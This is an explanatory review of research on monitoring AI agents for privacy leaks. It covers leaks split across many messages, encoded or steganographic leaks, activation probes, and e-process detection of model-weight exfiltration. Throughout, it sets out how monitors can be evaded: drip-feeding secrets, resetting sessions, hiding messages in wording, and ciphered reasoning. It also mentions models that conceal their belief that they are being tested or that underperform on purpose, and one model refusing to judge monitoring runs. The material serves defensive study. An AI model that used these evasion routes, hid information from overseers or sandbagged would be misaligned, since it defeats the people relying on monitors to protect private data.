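A monitor that reviews one email at a time can approve a series of emails that together give away a secret. Suppose an agent sends Dana Reyes's contractor three messages in the week before her leave. The first says that Reyes takes a short break at 10 and another at 3. The second asks the contractor not to book the small meeting room just before lunch, because Reyes uses it. The third mentions that one shelf of the office fridge is hers. Each message looks like office housekeeping, but someone who reads all three might guess that she injects insulin. An agent could also send her card number four digits at a time, so no single email would contain anything a card-number detector recognises.

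Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ judged alone, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1})$ be a score that also uses the earlier turns. Risk has accumulated if the session as a whole breaks a policy and

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

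where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the alarm thresholds for the two scores. No turn looks dangerous alone, but the history gives the leak away.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines the problem in a group of agents that each hold part of a private fact. When the agents, as a defence, reasoned about what the person asking might be trying to work out, they leaked less but became noticeably worse at harmless requests. Letting the agents consult one another before answering gave a better balance. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes leakage by combination as the kind that per-step controls address least.

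Leaks spread over many steps seem to be rare in ordinary work. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that most leaks came early, and they confirmed no case of a secret rebuilt from harmless pieces. They also tested whether a secret could show in an agent's behaviour without appearing in its messages. They used a classifier to tell apart 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret, based on features such as the number of tool calls. It was right 56.6 per cent of the time after five turns and 50 per cent after twenty, and they traced the temporary rise to how they had built the test. A leak in small pieces is therefore mainly a worry when somebody is extracting the data deliberately.

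### Adding up small scores

The obvious way to catch a leak spread over many steps is to keep a running total of risk scores. Suppose a monitor scores each step for risk and raises an alarm at 5. If an attacker extracts a little data at a time and each step scores 1.5, that alarm never sounds. A second alarm, set to sound when the total reaches 10, would sound at step seven, when the total is 10.5.

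But harmless steps rarely score exactly zero. If they average 0.1, the total reaches 10 after 100 steps, and an agent that works all day will set off the alarm without leaking anything. Raising the threshold only delays the false alarm and lets an attacker leak more before it goes off.

A monitor can instead let old scores fade, or count only recent ones. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for finance agents, keeps a decaying risk score for the user's requests and uses the last five step scores to decide whether a cheaper or a more advanced model should judge the next action. The table applies simple versions of these ideas to three invented runs, with the alarm always set at 10. The fading total loses 10 per cent of its value at each step.

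| Run | Plain total | Fading total | Sum of last five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak scoring 1.5 at every step | Alarm at step 7 | Alarm at step 11 | Never (peaks at 7.5) |
| Leak scoring 1.5 at every tenth step, 0 otherwise | Alarm at step 70 | Never (peaks at 2.3) | Never (peaks at 1.5) |
| Harmless run scoring 0.1 at every step | False alarm at step 100 | Never (peaks at 1.0) | Never (peaks at 0.5) |

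Fading removes the false alarm but lets an attacker leak data slowly without being caught. A lower threshold on the five-step sum would catch the fast leak but still miss the slow one. Keeping a separate total for each record and recipient would probably help, because a hundred emails to suppliers would then add nothing to the total for what the contractor has learned about Reyes.

### NIMBUS

The total means more if each score measures how much of a particular secret has got out. NIMBUS, part of the prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tries to do this for credentials. Ideally it would measure $I_t$, the mutual information between the secret and the agent's output at turn $t$, given the conversation so far. It would then keep the sum over all $T$ turns within a budget $B$:

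$$I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_T \le B$$

Mutual information is in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities an attacker has to consider.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, so NIMBUS estimates it with a guessing game. A trained model called a critic reads the output and the conversation, then tries to pick the real secret out of a line-up with 16 decoys. If it gives the real secret probability $p_t$, the formula for the turn's score reduces to

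$$\hat{I}_t = \log_2(17\,p_t)$$

When an output reveals nothing, the critic should give all 17 candidates the same probability, for a score of 0. A probability of one in six scores 1.5 bits, and complete certainty scores 4.09. NIMBUS adds up the scores, starts removing suspicious text at 90 per cent of the budget and blocks the output at 100 per cent. With a budget of 10 bits, turns that score 1.5 bits each would reach the limit at the seventh, as in the example above.

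A turn can never score more than 4.09, even if it contains the whole password, so NIMBUS needs at least three turns to reach a budget of 10. To catch large leaks, the prototype relies on planted fake credentials and a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The score can also be too low, because this type of estimate is a lower bound on the true information, so a total under budget doesn't prove that the secret is safe.

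The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of a credential.

| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0% | 0% | – |
| Planted fake credentials | 6% | 0% | – |
| Llama Guard, one turn at a time | 12% | 4% | 18 |
| NIMBUS, budget of 10 bits | 90% | 0% | 9 |

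The gap is far too large to be chance, but 45 detections out of 50 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 96 per cent. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* calls the result preliminary because the set was small and built in-house. A more serious limitation is that every conversation contained an attack. NIMBUS's zero rate of false blocks therefore doesn't show whether it avoids the main weakness of running totals, which is a false alarm at the end of a long harmless run.

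NIMBUS mostly missed conversations in which the attacks came early and the session ended before the total crossed the limit. An attacker could also start a new session to reset the total, unless the company stores it between sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting the work across many user accounts has a similar effect on any monitor that scores one agent's context at a time.

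A developer using NIMBUS for personnel records would have to choose the secret carefully. If the secret were Reyes's whole record, even the correct handover note would score highly, because her leave date would help the critic pick her record out from the others. The developer would have to give the critic only the fields the contractor isn't allowed to have, and train it to recognise that breaks and a fridge shelf can point to diabetes.

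### PRISM scores a secret as the model writes it

A secret also takes many tokens to write, so a monitor can try to stop the output before the secret is complete. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) does this for credentials passing between agents. Although the paper describes leakage as accumulating risk, PRISM scores each token afresh instead of keeping a running total. Only one of its 16 signals uses the earlier scores, by measuring the share of steps at which the risk has risen.

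The signals fall into six groups:

- the size and variance of the model's internal activity;
- how much attention the model pays to public, private and system text;
- signs of copying, namely low uncertainty about the next token, overlap with source text and repetition;
- text that looks like an identifier, a long number or a credential;
- how far probability is concentrated on a few tokens, and on credential-like tokens;
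- credential-related keywords, tool use and the rising-risk signal.

PRISM combines them in a logistic formula, where $\mathbf{f}_t$ holds the signals at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}$ their weights and $b$ a constant:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{f}_t + b)}}$$

PRISM lets a token pass if its score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is at least 0.30, and stops the output if the score reaches 0.60. The signals with the largest weights are identifier-like text (0.883), concentrated probability (0.778) and low uncertainty (0.554), while seven signals ended up with a weight of zero. With $b = -2.195$, a token that is average on every signal scores 0.10. If the three strongest signals are each one standard deviation above average, the score rises to about 0.51, and PRISM masks the token.

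The uncertainty signal is used because a model's uncertainty about the next character is very low when it copies a password, but it is also low when the model copies an invoice number. On a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty averaged 0.094 in outputs that leaked and 0.183 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups, so this signal alone separates them poorly.

Tapwal and colleagues trained the weights on 195 tasks with healthcare credentials and tested PRISM on 2,000 tasks with payment credentials. Four agents worked in sequence, and without a defence they leaked a secret in 71.2 per cent of the tasks. The last column of the table gives the leaks stopped as a share of the tasks that would have leaked.

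| Defence | Tasks that still leaked | Published recall | Leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect-secrets, a credential scanner | 43.3% | 27.9% | 39% |
| Trained classifier | 19.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Model that tags sensitive tokens | 15.0% | 56.2% | 79% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2% | 100% |

PRISM's recall of 71.2 per cent is odd, because it let nothing through. Tapwal and colleagues explain the figure in two different ways, once as a share of tasks and once as a share of suspicious passages. It seems more likely that they divided by all the tasks instead of only those that leaked without a defence, because for PRISM and seven of the eight other defences, the published recall is exactly 71.2 minus the percentage of tasks that still leaked.

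The false alarm figures are harder to reconcile. The paper reports a false positive rate of zero, yet 30.8 per cent of the clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, above the level at which PRISM stops the output. It also reports that 89.3 per cent of outputs passed unchanged, which can't be right if PRISM removed secrets from 71.2 per cent of them. PRISM may well stop most copied credentials, but these results don't show how much legitimate work it would also stop.

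In a smaller analysis, 18 of PRISM's 25 first alarms came from the planning agent, which hadn't retrieved any secret. PRISM was probably reacting to requests that sounded like attacks, which is more useful against an attacker than against a careless agent.

Leaks that an agent deliberately splits across steps are outside PRISM's scope. Its backup check compares hashed eight-character sequences from the finished output with the protected secrets, but four digits of Reyes's card number are too short to match. PRISM is also poorly suited to catching a leak of her diagnosis, since a sentence about fridge shelves doesn't look like a credential and the model can word it in many ways.

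### Whole runs, windows and ledgers

A language model can look directly for the connection between distant messages if it receives enough of the run. The simplest design gives it the whole run so far at every step, so over a 200-step run the monitor reads 20,100 steps, counting repeats. A monitor that receives only the latest ten steps reads 1,955, but it can connect the messages about Reyes only if the agent sends them within the same ten-step window.

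Asking for a verdict at every step also gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. A monitor with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt 63 per cent of harmless 200-step runs. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models re-read a growing run at each step and decide whether to stop it. The 1,139 runs contained hazards such as deleted files and overheated equipment, not leaks. On average, the models stopped 46.6 per cent of the runs before the first sign of danger and 0.4 per cent too late. Some models were reacting to single words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped in time in 115 runs that it had previously stopped too early.

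Access to the whole run doesn't help a monitor much unless it works out what has changed during the run. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compares guardrails for business agents on a risk score where lower is better. A rule that checked single steps scored 0.59, and one that could also check earlier steps scored 0.50. A language-model judge scored 0.32, and GuardAgent, which was built to reason about the run, scored 0.20.

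An attacker can also hide the connection between steps. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, split each of 50 harmful tasks, including fraud and harassment, into subtasks that looked harmless. In one case, this lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50 to 10 per cent. Monitors that received the sequence of subtasks recognised the harmful intent with up to 86 per cent accuracy, but did much worse when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Better prompts and voting among several monitors didn't reliably fix this, and more capable models weren't consistently better monitors. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* studies the problem on a larger scale, with 4,634 tasks and a separate monitor that follows the whole conversation.

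Unrelated steps matter less if the monitor first writes down only the relevant facts. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this list a ledger in *Paranoid Monitors*. One model reads the full run and extracts facts in neutral language, and a second judges the ledger without reading the run. A ledger for the messages about Reyes might look like this:

| When | What the message says about Reyes | Recipient |
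|---|---|---|
| Monday | Takes breaks at 10 and 3 | Contractor |
| Tuesday | Uses a private room before lunch | Contractor |
| Thursday | Has her own shelf in the fridge | Contractor |

The judge now has the three clues on adjacent lines, although hundreds of other steps may have separated them in the run.

Yang and colleagues tested ledgers on an agent that read emails and paid its user's friends. In the case closest to a spread-out leak, the agent replaced a forbidden payment of $9,500 with three payments of $3,100, separated by harmless messages. Monitors rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave good and bad runs nearly the same average score when it read the whole run at once. With a ledger, the bad runs scored over 1.5 points higher for most types of violation.

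The ledger had an advantage besides tidiness, however, because its extraction prompt was written for the particular violation in each test, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for concerning behaviour. In the split-payment test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80 to 100 per cent of the runs when it read them directly, apparently because it took the task for a request to help with money laundering. The ledger's neutral wording avoided the refusals, but sometimes made the payments sound so ordinary that the judge missed the pattern. A ledger for Reyes could fail in the same way if its first model left out the fridge shelf as irrelevant.

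Tracking links between steps has also helped against sabotage. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread an attack over several code changes. Monitors were still easy to evade when they were only given more history. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious connections between the changes cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93 to 47 per cent.

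### Accuracy in longer runs

The effect of longer runs depends on the monitor. In Yang and colleagues' test, the monitors that read everything rated longer runs as too suspicious, and beyond 30,000 tokens some rated harmless runs as more suspicious than bad ones. A company that responded by raising the alarm threshold would miss real leaks.

Differences in conversation length can also make a monitor look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack had three user turns and all the other conversations had one, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. They therefore built their own test from eight-turn conversations, pairing each harmful one with a harmless one of the same length on a similar topic.

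Their monitor keeps a running score of the conversation, based on how far the topic has drifted, which sensitive details have come out and whether the model is refusing less often. They tested it on 972 human-written conversations, each with three user turns, and measured how often a harmful conversation scored above a harmless one. The rate was 91.9 per cent for the running score, 99.7 per cent for Qwen3Guard and 69.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3, the last two of which read the whole transcript. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have inflated all three figures.

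The part of their monitor that counts disclosed details did badly on the leaks most like the one about Reyes. The harmless conversations in those tests were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and they contained so many names and places that they could score higher than conversations that gradually exposed a fictional private person. Catching such leaks requires knowing which details the recipient is allowed to have.

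Some leaks leave no evidence in the run at all. Xu studied a service that holds several customers' data and sometimes gives one customer another's record. If someone asks for their blood type and the answer is "O+", nothing in the text shows whose blood type it is. Xu uses a standard bound to show how well a monitor can do with one run:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

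Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's detection rate and the share of harmless cases it lets through. Total variation (TV) measures how different leaking runs ($P_1$) look from clean ones ($P_0$), from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. When TV is 0, no monitor can exceed 50 per cent balanced accuracy. The models Xu tested stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 per cent whether the run had 2 turns or 64.

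Running the request again with different data in the other customer's account supplies the missing evidence, because a change in the answer shows that it depended on that account. Given both runs and a rule for comparing them, seven models averaged 90.0 per cent on short exchanges and 86.3 per cent on 16-turn runs. As runs grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or improved by up to 9. The two that declined had been nearly perfect on short runs, so a company can't rely on a short test to choose a monitor for long ones.

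## Can a monitor detect sensitive data that has been encoded?

A hijacked agent could encode Dana Reyes's record so that nobody would recognise it, then send it out. How well a monitor can detect this depends on the encoding. A program can reverse a standard encoding such as Base64 almost instantly. An unfamiliar encoding produces odd-looking text that the monitor can't decode. Steganography hides data in text that looks ordinary, so the monitor may find nothing to flag. Agents rarely have a legitimate reason to encode or hide a private record, so detectors for encoded data matter mainly when an attacker has planted instructions or the agent is trying to evade its monitor.

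### What the text gives away

A monitor can decode text that uses a standard encoding and then run its usual checks. Decoding doesn't improve those checks, so a short keyword list would still miss a paraphrase of the sensitive data.

If the monitor doesn't recognize the encoding, it can still hold the email because it contains something that isn't language. This rule would suit a handover note, which shouldn't contain unreadable strings, but it would suit a coding agent less well because code is full of hashes and identifiers. A monitor can also measure how unusual the text is, such as by its perplexity or its share of digits.

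Researchers often compare such detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random encoded text gets a higher score $s$ than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{encoded}} > s_{\text{ordinary}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{encoded}} = s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

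Suppose a monitor gives two encoded emails scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two ordinary ones 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an encoded email with an ordinary one, and the encoded email scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show the false positive rate at the threshold a company uses.

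In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested text detectors on nine kinds of encoding. They trained the classifiers on eight kinds and tested them on the ninth, to simulate an encoding that was new to the monitor.

| Text detector | Average AUC | AUC on its worst encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.518 | – |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| Small language model (DeBERTa) | 0.846 | 0.295 |
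| Classifier based on Qwen 7B rereading the text | 0.890 | 0.084 |

Perplexity was almost useless. The trained classifiers did fairly well on average but failed badly on some encodings. An AUC of 0.084 means the classifier nearly always ranked the encoded text as less suspicious than the ordinary text.

Steganography is even harder to detect. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that odd wording can be a harmless leftover from training, and that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal. The classical approach compares a text with samples known to be clean, meaning free of hidden messages. Nobody has such samples for a model's reasoning, because collecting them would require a way to tell which reasoning is clean. Some schemes also produce text with exactly the same statistics as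 clean text, which no test of the text alone can detect.

### Activation probes

Some of the missing evidence may be inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (3,584 numbers per list in Qwen 7B). An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from these numbers, such as whether the model is encoding something. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, as PRISM does with its signals.

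To train the probe, researchers run the model on examples with and without the property and adjust the probe's weights until its scores separate the two groups. The model already computes the activations, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. Anthropic found that simple probes for jailbreaks performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size, while adding almost no computation.

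A probe might detect encoding that leaves no clear sign in the text, because the model has to work out the encoded version from the original. The probe might even detect this before the model writes anything. The model computes its first word from the activations at the end of the prompt, so those can already reflect what it is about to do. A probe also would not flag the Base64 encoding that email software applies to attachments, because the model doesn't produce it.

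However, probes can learn misleading shortcuts. In one of Revankar and colleagues' tests, a probe perfectly separated two groups of prompts at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token and hasn't yet used the context. The groups happened to end in different tokens. When the researchers matched the endings and the credentials, the AUC at that layer fell to 0.5. It stayed above 0.96 in the later layers, so those differences didn't explain the probe's success there.

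### MIRAGE detects the act of encoding

Revankar and colleagues trained their main probe on eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The nine kinds of encoding ranged from simple ciphers to messages hidden in the choice of words. They trained the probe on eight kinds and tested it on the ninth, as with the text classifiers.

The probe's average AUC was between 0.997 and 1.000 for seven of the eight models and 0.975 for the other, Mistral 7B. The probe did worst on Mistral's most natural-looking text, messages hidden in a paraphrased story, where the AUC fell to 0.762. When Mistral hid a meaning in its choice of words, its activity resembled its activity during ordinary writing.

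The probe also did better than a classifier based on the same model rereading its finished text. On Qwen 7B, with the prompts formatted the same way, the probe scored 0.997 and the rereading classifier scored 0.903. The model's activity during writing therefore contained useful evidence that was harder to recover by rereading the text.

In a more realistic test, planted instructions told the models to encode a credential, and the harmless examples were ordinary responses to a wide range of requests. The AUC was 0.928 to 0.969 on four models. For Qwen 14B it was 0.640, because the model refused most of the 1,266 attacks and the test counted those refusals as cases to detect. Only 35 of its outputs contained an encoded credential, and on those the AUC was 1.000.

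In the test closest to real agent work, Qwen 7B had five tools, including email and a code interpreter, and credentials in its instructions. The test included 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. The full monitor, also called MIRAGE, combined the probe with a second reading at the end of the prompt, which was meant to catch cases where the agent has a tool do the encoding.

| What the agent did | Attacks | Detected by |
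|---|---|---|
| Encoded the credential itself | 31 | Probe during writing: 31 |
| Had a tool encode it | 23 | Reading at the end of the prompt: 19 |
| Refused | 27 | Not needed to prevent a leak |

The monitor therefore caught 50 of the 54 attacks that the agent didn't refuse. The published figure is 69 out of 81, and the 69 must include 19 refusals. The monitor's AUC over the whole test was 0.918, compared with 0.677 for the writing probe alone.

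It isn't clear what the second reading detects. It averaged 0.11 when the agent was about to use a tool for an attack and 0.62 in the comparison group. The paper describes the comparison group in one place as runs in which the model did the encoding itself and in another as harmless computing tasks. If the second description is right, the reading may distinguish attacks from harmless requests rather than one way of encoding from another.

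### False alarms on harmless encoding

The probe flagged none of 1,489 ordinary responses, but few of those involved encoding. Revankar and colleagues therefore also tested it on 46 harmless tasks related to encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works.

| Model | AUC on the encoding left out of training | Harmless encoding tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
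| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.000 | 100% |

The probe on Phi-3.5 separated encoding from other writing with a perfect AUC, but its false positive rate on harmless explanations of encodings was 100 per cent. Phi-3.5's activity was much the same whether it was explaining an encoding or using one to hide a credential, so the probe flagged both. For Mistral, adding 200 harmless explanations to the calibration examples cut the false positive rate to about 5 per cent.

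Even the zero for Qwen should be read with some caution, because in another small test the probe fired on five harmless writing puzzles and five explanations of encodings. Their average scores were 0.76 and 0.72, close to the 0.81 for five malicious requests and far above the alarm threshold of 0.307. The paper concludes that the probe detects encoding in a broad sense, whatever its purpose.

Revankar and colleagues also tried to evade the probe, including with 120 prompts written to do so. At the normal threshold, no attempt both avoided detection and produced a recoverable secret. They didn't test an attacker who can retrain the model.

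If Reyes's employer ran its agent on a suitable model, MIRAGE would have a good chance of catching the Base64 row. It probably wouldn't flag a plain sentence about her diabetes, because the agent wouldn't be encoding anything. It also can't distinguish an encoded medical record from an encoded company logo.

### CIFT looks for access to a credential

CIFT, part of the prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tries to detect when a model is about to misuse a credential, whatever form the output will take. Chauhan and Revankar, two of MIRAGE's researchers, developed it.

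It might seem natural to read the activations at the credential itself. But a language model processes text from left to right, so those activations can't reflect an attacker's request that comes later. CIFT instead reads the end of the prompt, after both the credential and the request, in the last quarter of the model's layers. At each layer $\ell$, it measures how far the activations $z$ are from their average on 500 harmless prompts:

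$$D_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(z_{\ell,k} - \mu_{\ell,k})^2}{\sigma^2_{\ell,k} + \lambda}}$$

Here $k$ indexes the activations, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are their averages and variances on the harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by very small variances. A change in an activation therefore adds more to the distance if that activation normally varies little. A small neural network combines the distances from all the layers into one score.

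The table gives results for Qwen 7B on prompts that CIFT hadn't trained on.

| Detector | AUC | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate text match | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Llama Guard | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| CIFT | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

CIFT also performed well on encodings left out of its training, while the text detectors got worse on several of them. However, CIFT had an advantage because it read the model's activity just after an attacker's request, whereas the other detectors read only the output. It may have learned to recognise requests that sound like attacks instead of the use of a credential. On a separate mixture of public attacks, CIFT on its own caught 88 per cent with the same false positive rate, while an input filter caught 60 per cent with a false positive rate of 15 per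 cent.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes these as controlled laboratory results that were possible partly because the researchers knew where each credential was. It calls for independent replication and doesn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. CIFT probably wouldn't help with a careless handover note, since the manager's request is harmless and the agent has a good reason to open Reyes's record.

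### Who can read the activations?

A company can use these probes only if it has access to the model's internals. It can add a probe to an open model that it runs on its own computers, but the provider of a closed model normally returns only text and tool calls. *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, points out that customers then have to trust the provider to do this monitoring. It reports that OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token and passes worrying signals on for closer investigation. A provider could detect encoding this way, but it wouldn't know that Reyes's first-aid officer is allowed to see her diagnosis and the contractor isn't.

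The researcher's team also trained probes on open models to predict whether an agent's next tool call was risky. The probes were right 90.3 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5 per cent on Gemma 3 27B. The post raises the possibility that the probes partly relied on clues already in the text, which a cheaper monitor could have read directly.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a way to detect a hidden message without decoding it or inspecting the model's internals. If only some readers can decode the message, the text containing it should help them more than it helps other readers.

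Their test uses a receiver, which may be able to decode the text, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the text $Z$. If $U$ is the best average score that each can achieve, the text's value to each is

$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without } Z)$$

$$I_{\text{sen}} = U_{\text{sen}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\text{sen}}(\text{without } Z)$$

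The steganographic gap is the difference between these values. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}} \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose both models have to pick Reyes's illness from a list of ten. Without the handover note, each is right 10 per cent of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90 per cent of the time and the sentinel 30 per cent. The note raises the receiver's accuracy by 80 percentage points and the sentinel's by 20, so the gap is 60 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. An auditor who got this result would have good reason to suspect a hidden message, even if the note seemed to be only about invoices.

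In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips and rewarded some of them for using code words for heads and tails in their reasoning. The table shows how much the reasoning of a model with four code words helped different sentinels predict the coin's final state. That reasoning helped the model itself by 52 percentage points.

| Sentinel | Gain from the reasoning | Normalised gap |
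|---|---|---|
| Model that used no code words | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Model that used two of the four | 37 points | 0.29 |
| The same model | 52 points | About 0 |

The gap therefore depends on the sentinel's ability as well as on the text. In a related test, sentinels with more time to reason worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank. A company could give its monitor more time to reason about a strange message. In another test, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. A monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may be better at reading the agent's codes, but it may also miss more of the same problems the agent misses.

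Data can leak even when the gap is zero. In a test with loan applications, a model learned to write summaries whose tone gave away the right decision. An untrained model could predict the decision from the tone just as accurately, so there was no positive gap. If any capable reader could guess Reyes's illness from the note about her blood-sugar checks, that note would have no gap either, and an ordinary language-model monitor would have to catch it.

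The auditor also needs a receiver that can decode the message. When a model hides information in its own reasoning, the same model can be the receiver. When an agent emails an outsider, the auditor may have only a copy of the agent, which might not be able to decode its own messages. In the loan test, the model learned to vary its tone with the applicant's nationality but couldn't recover the nationality from its own summaries. A receiver could also do badly on purpose to hide the gap. And an auditor who asked only about Reyes's illness would miss a hidden card number.

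### Evidence that builds up over an unlimited stream

A hidden leak may leave only a weak sign in each message, so a monitor may need to combine evidence from many messages. A running total like the one NIMBUS keeps can eventually raise a false alarm if harmless messages keep adding to it. An e-process avoids this by multiplying its evidence score after each observation by a factor chosen so that harmless activity doesn't increase the score on average.

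*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies the method to an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and tries to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that define it, by making small changes to the words the server returns. A trusted server replays each prompt with the same random seed and checks whether it gets the same words. Tiny numerical differences between the servers also cause mismatches, which appeared in 41 to 87 per cent of responses with no hidden data. The monitor therefore looks for mismatches that these differences are less likely to explain.

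Let $q$ be a cautious estimate of how often clean responses contain such a mismatch, and let $A_j$ be 1 if response $j$ contains one and 0 otherwise. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)$$

The monitor sets $\lambda_j$ from earlier responses, before it checks the new one. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda_j$ is 10/3. A suspicious mismatch then multiplies the evidence by 4, and a response without one multiplies it by 2/3. If clean responses contain a suspicious mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the average factor is

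$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$$

Suppose an attack raises the rate to 40 per cent. If four of the first ten responses are suspicious, the evidence is $4^4 \times (2/3)^6$, or about 22. If eight of the first twenty are suspicious, it is about 505.

The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Ville's inequality limits the chance that clean traffic reaches that level to 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that they set $q$ too low, so the overall limit is 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and the server stay similar to those used to estimate $q$. The actual system runs seven e-processes, each with a different standard for a suspicious mismatch, and averages their evidence.

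Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each of four models by resampling from one test set. When the attacker didn't know the random seed, the monitor detected the attack in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no alarms on clean streams. A simpler detector that raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token missed all of these attacks and flagged every clean stream.

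An attacker who knew the seed could make the changes look more like harmless mismatches. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker at three leakage rates, all below 0.05 bits per token.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

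The last two models produced more mismatches in clean traffic, which gave the attacker more cover.

### Why this doesn't protect a password

Model weights are so large that a monitor has plenty of time to detect their theft. Qwen3 32B has about 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, so sending them all at the middle rate in the table, 0.0258 bits per token, would take around 20 trillion tokens. The monitor typically raised an alarm after 85 responses.

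A random twelve-character password contains only about 79 bits. On Qwen3 30B-A3B, even the highest leak rate never triggered an alarm, and at that rate the whole password would leak in roughly ten responses. Even the fastest median detection, six responses for Llama and an attacker without the seed, could come too late, because about 130 bits could have leaked by then. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the leak may be enough to protect model weights but not small secrets.

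Replay detects a server that changes the model's output, so it also wouldn't detect a leak that the model itself produced. If planted text led the agent to encode Reyes's record, the trusted server would process the same text and should produce a matching encoded record.

The e-process could work with a different signal, such as a probe's alarms. Reyes's employer could measure how often the probe fires on harmless emails and then build up evidence from later alarms. This might catch an agent that leaks a little in many emails, but a single email is enough to disclose a diagnosis.

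### Turning internal activity into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Other tools try to describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of the model's activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions but doesn't directly reward true ones.

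Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions also included things the model could infer about a user, such as their occupation. A similar tool might therefore reveal that an agent had diabetes in mind when it wrote about Reyes's blood-sugar checks, though this is a guess.

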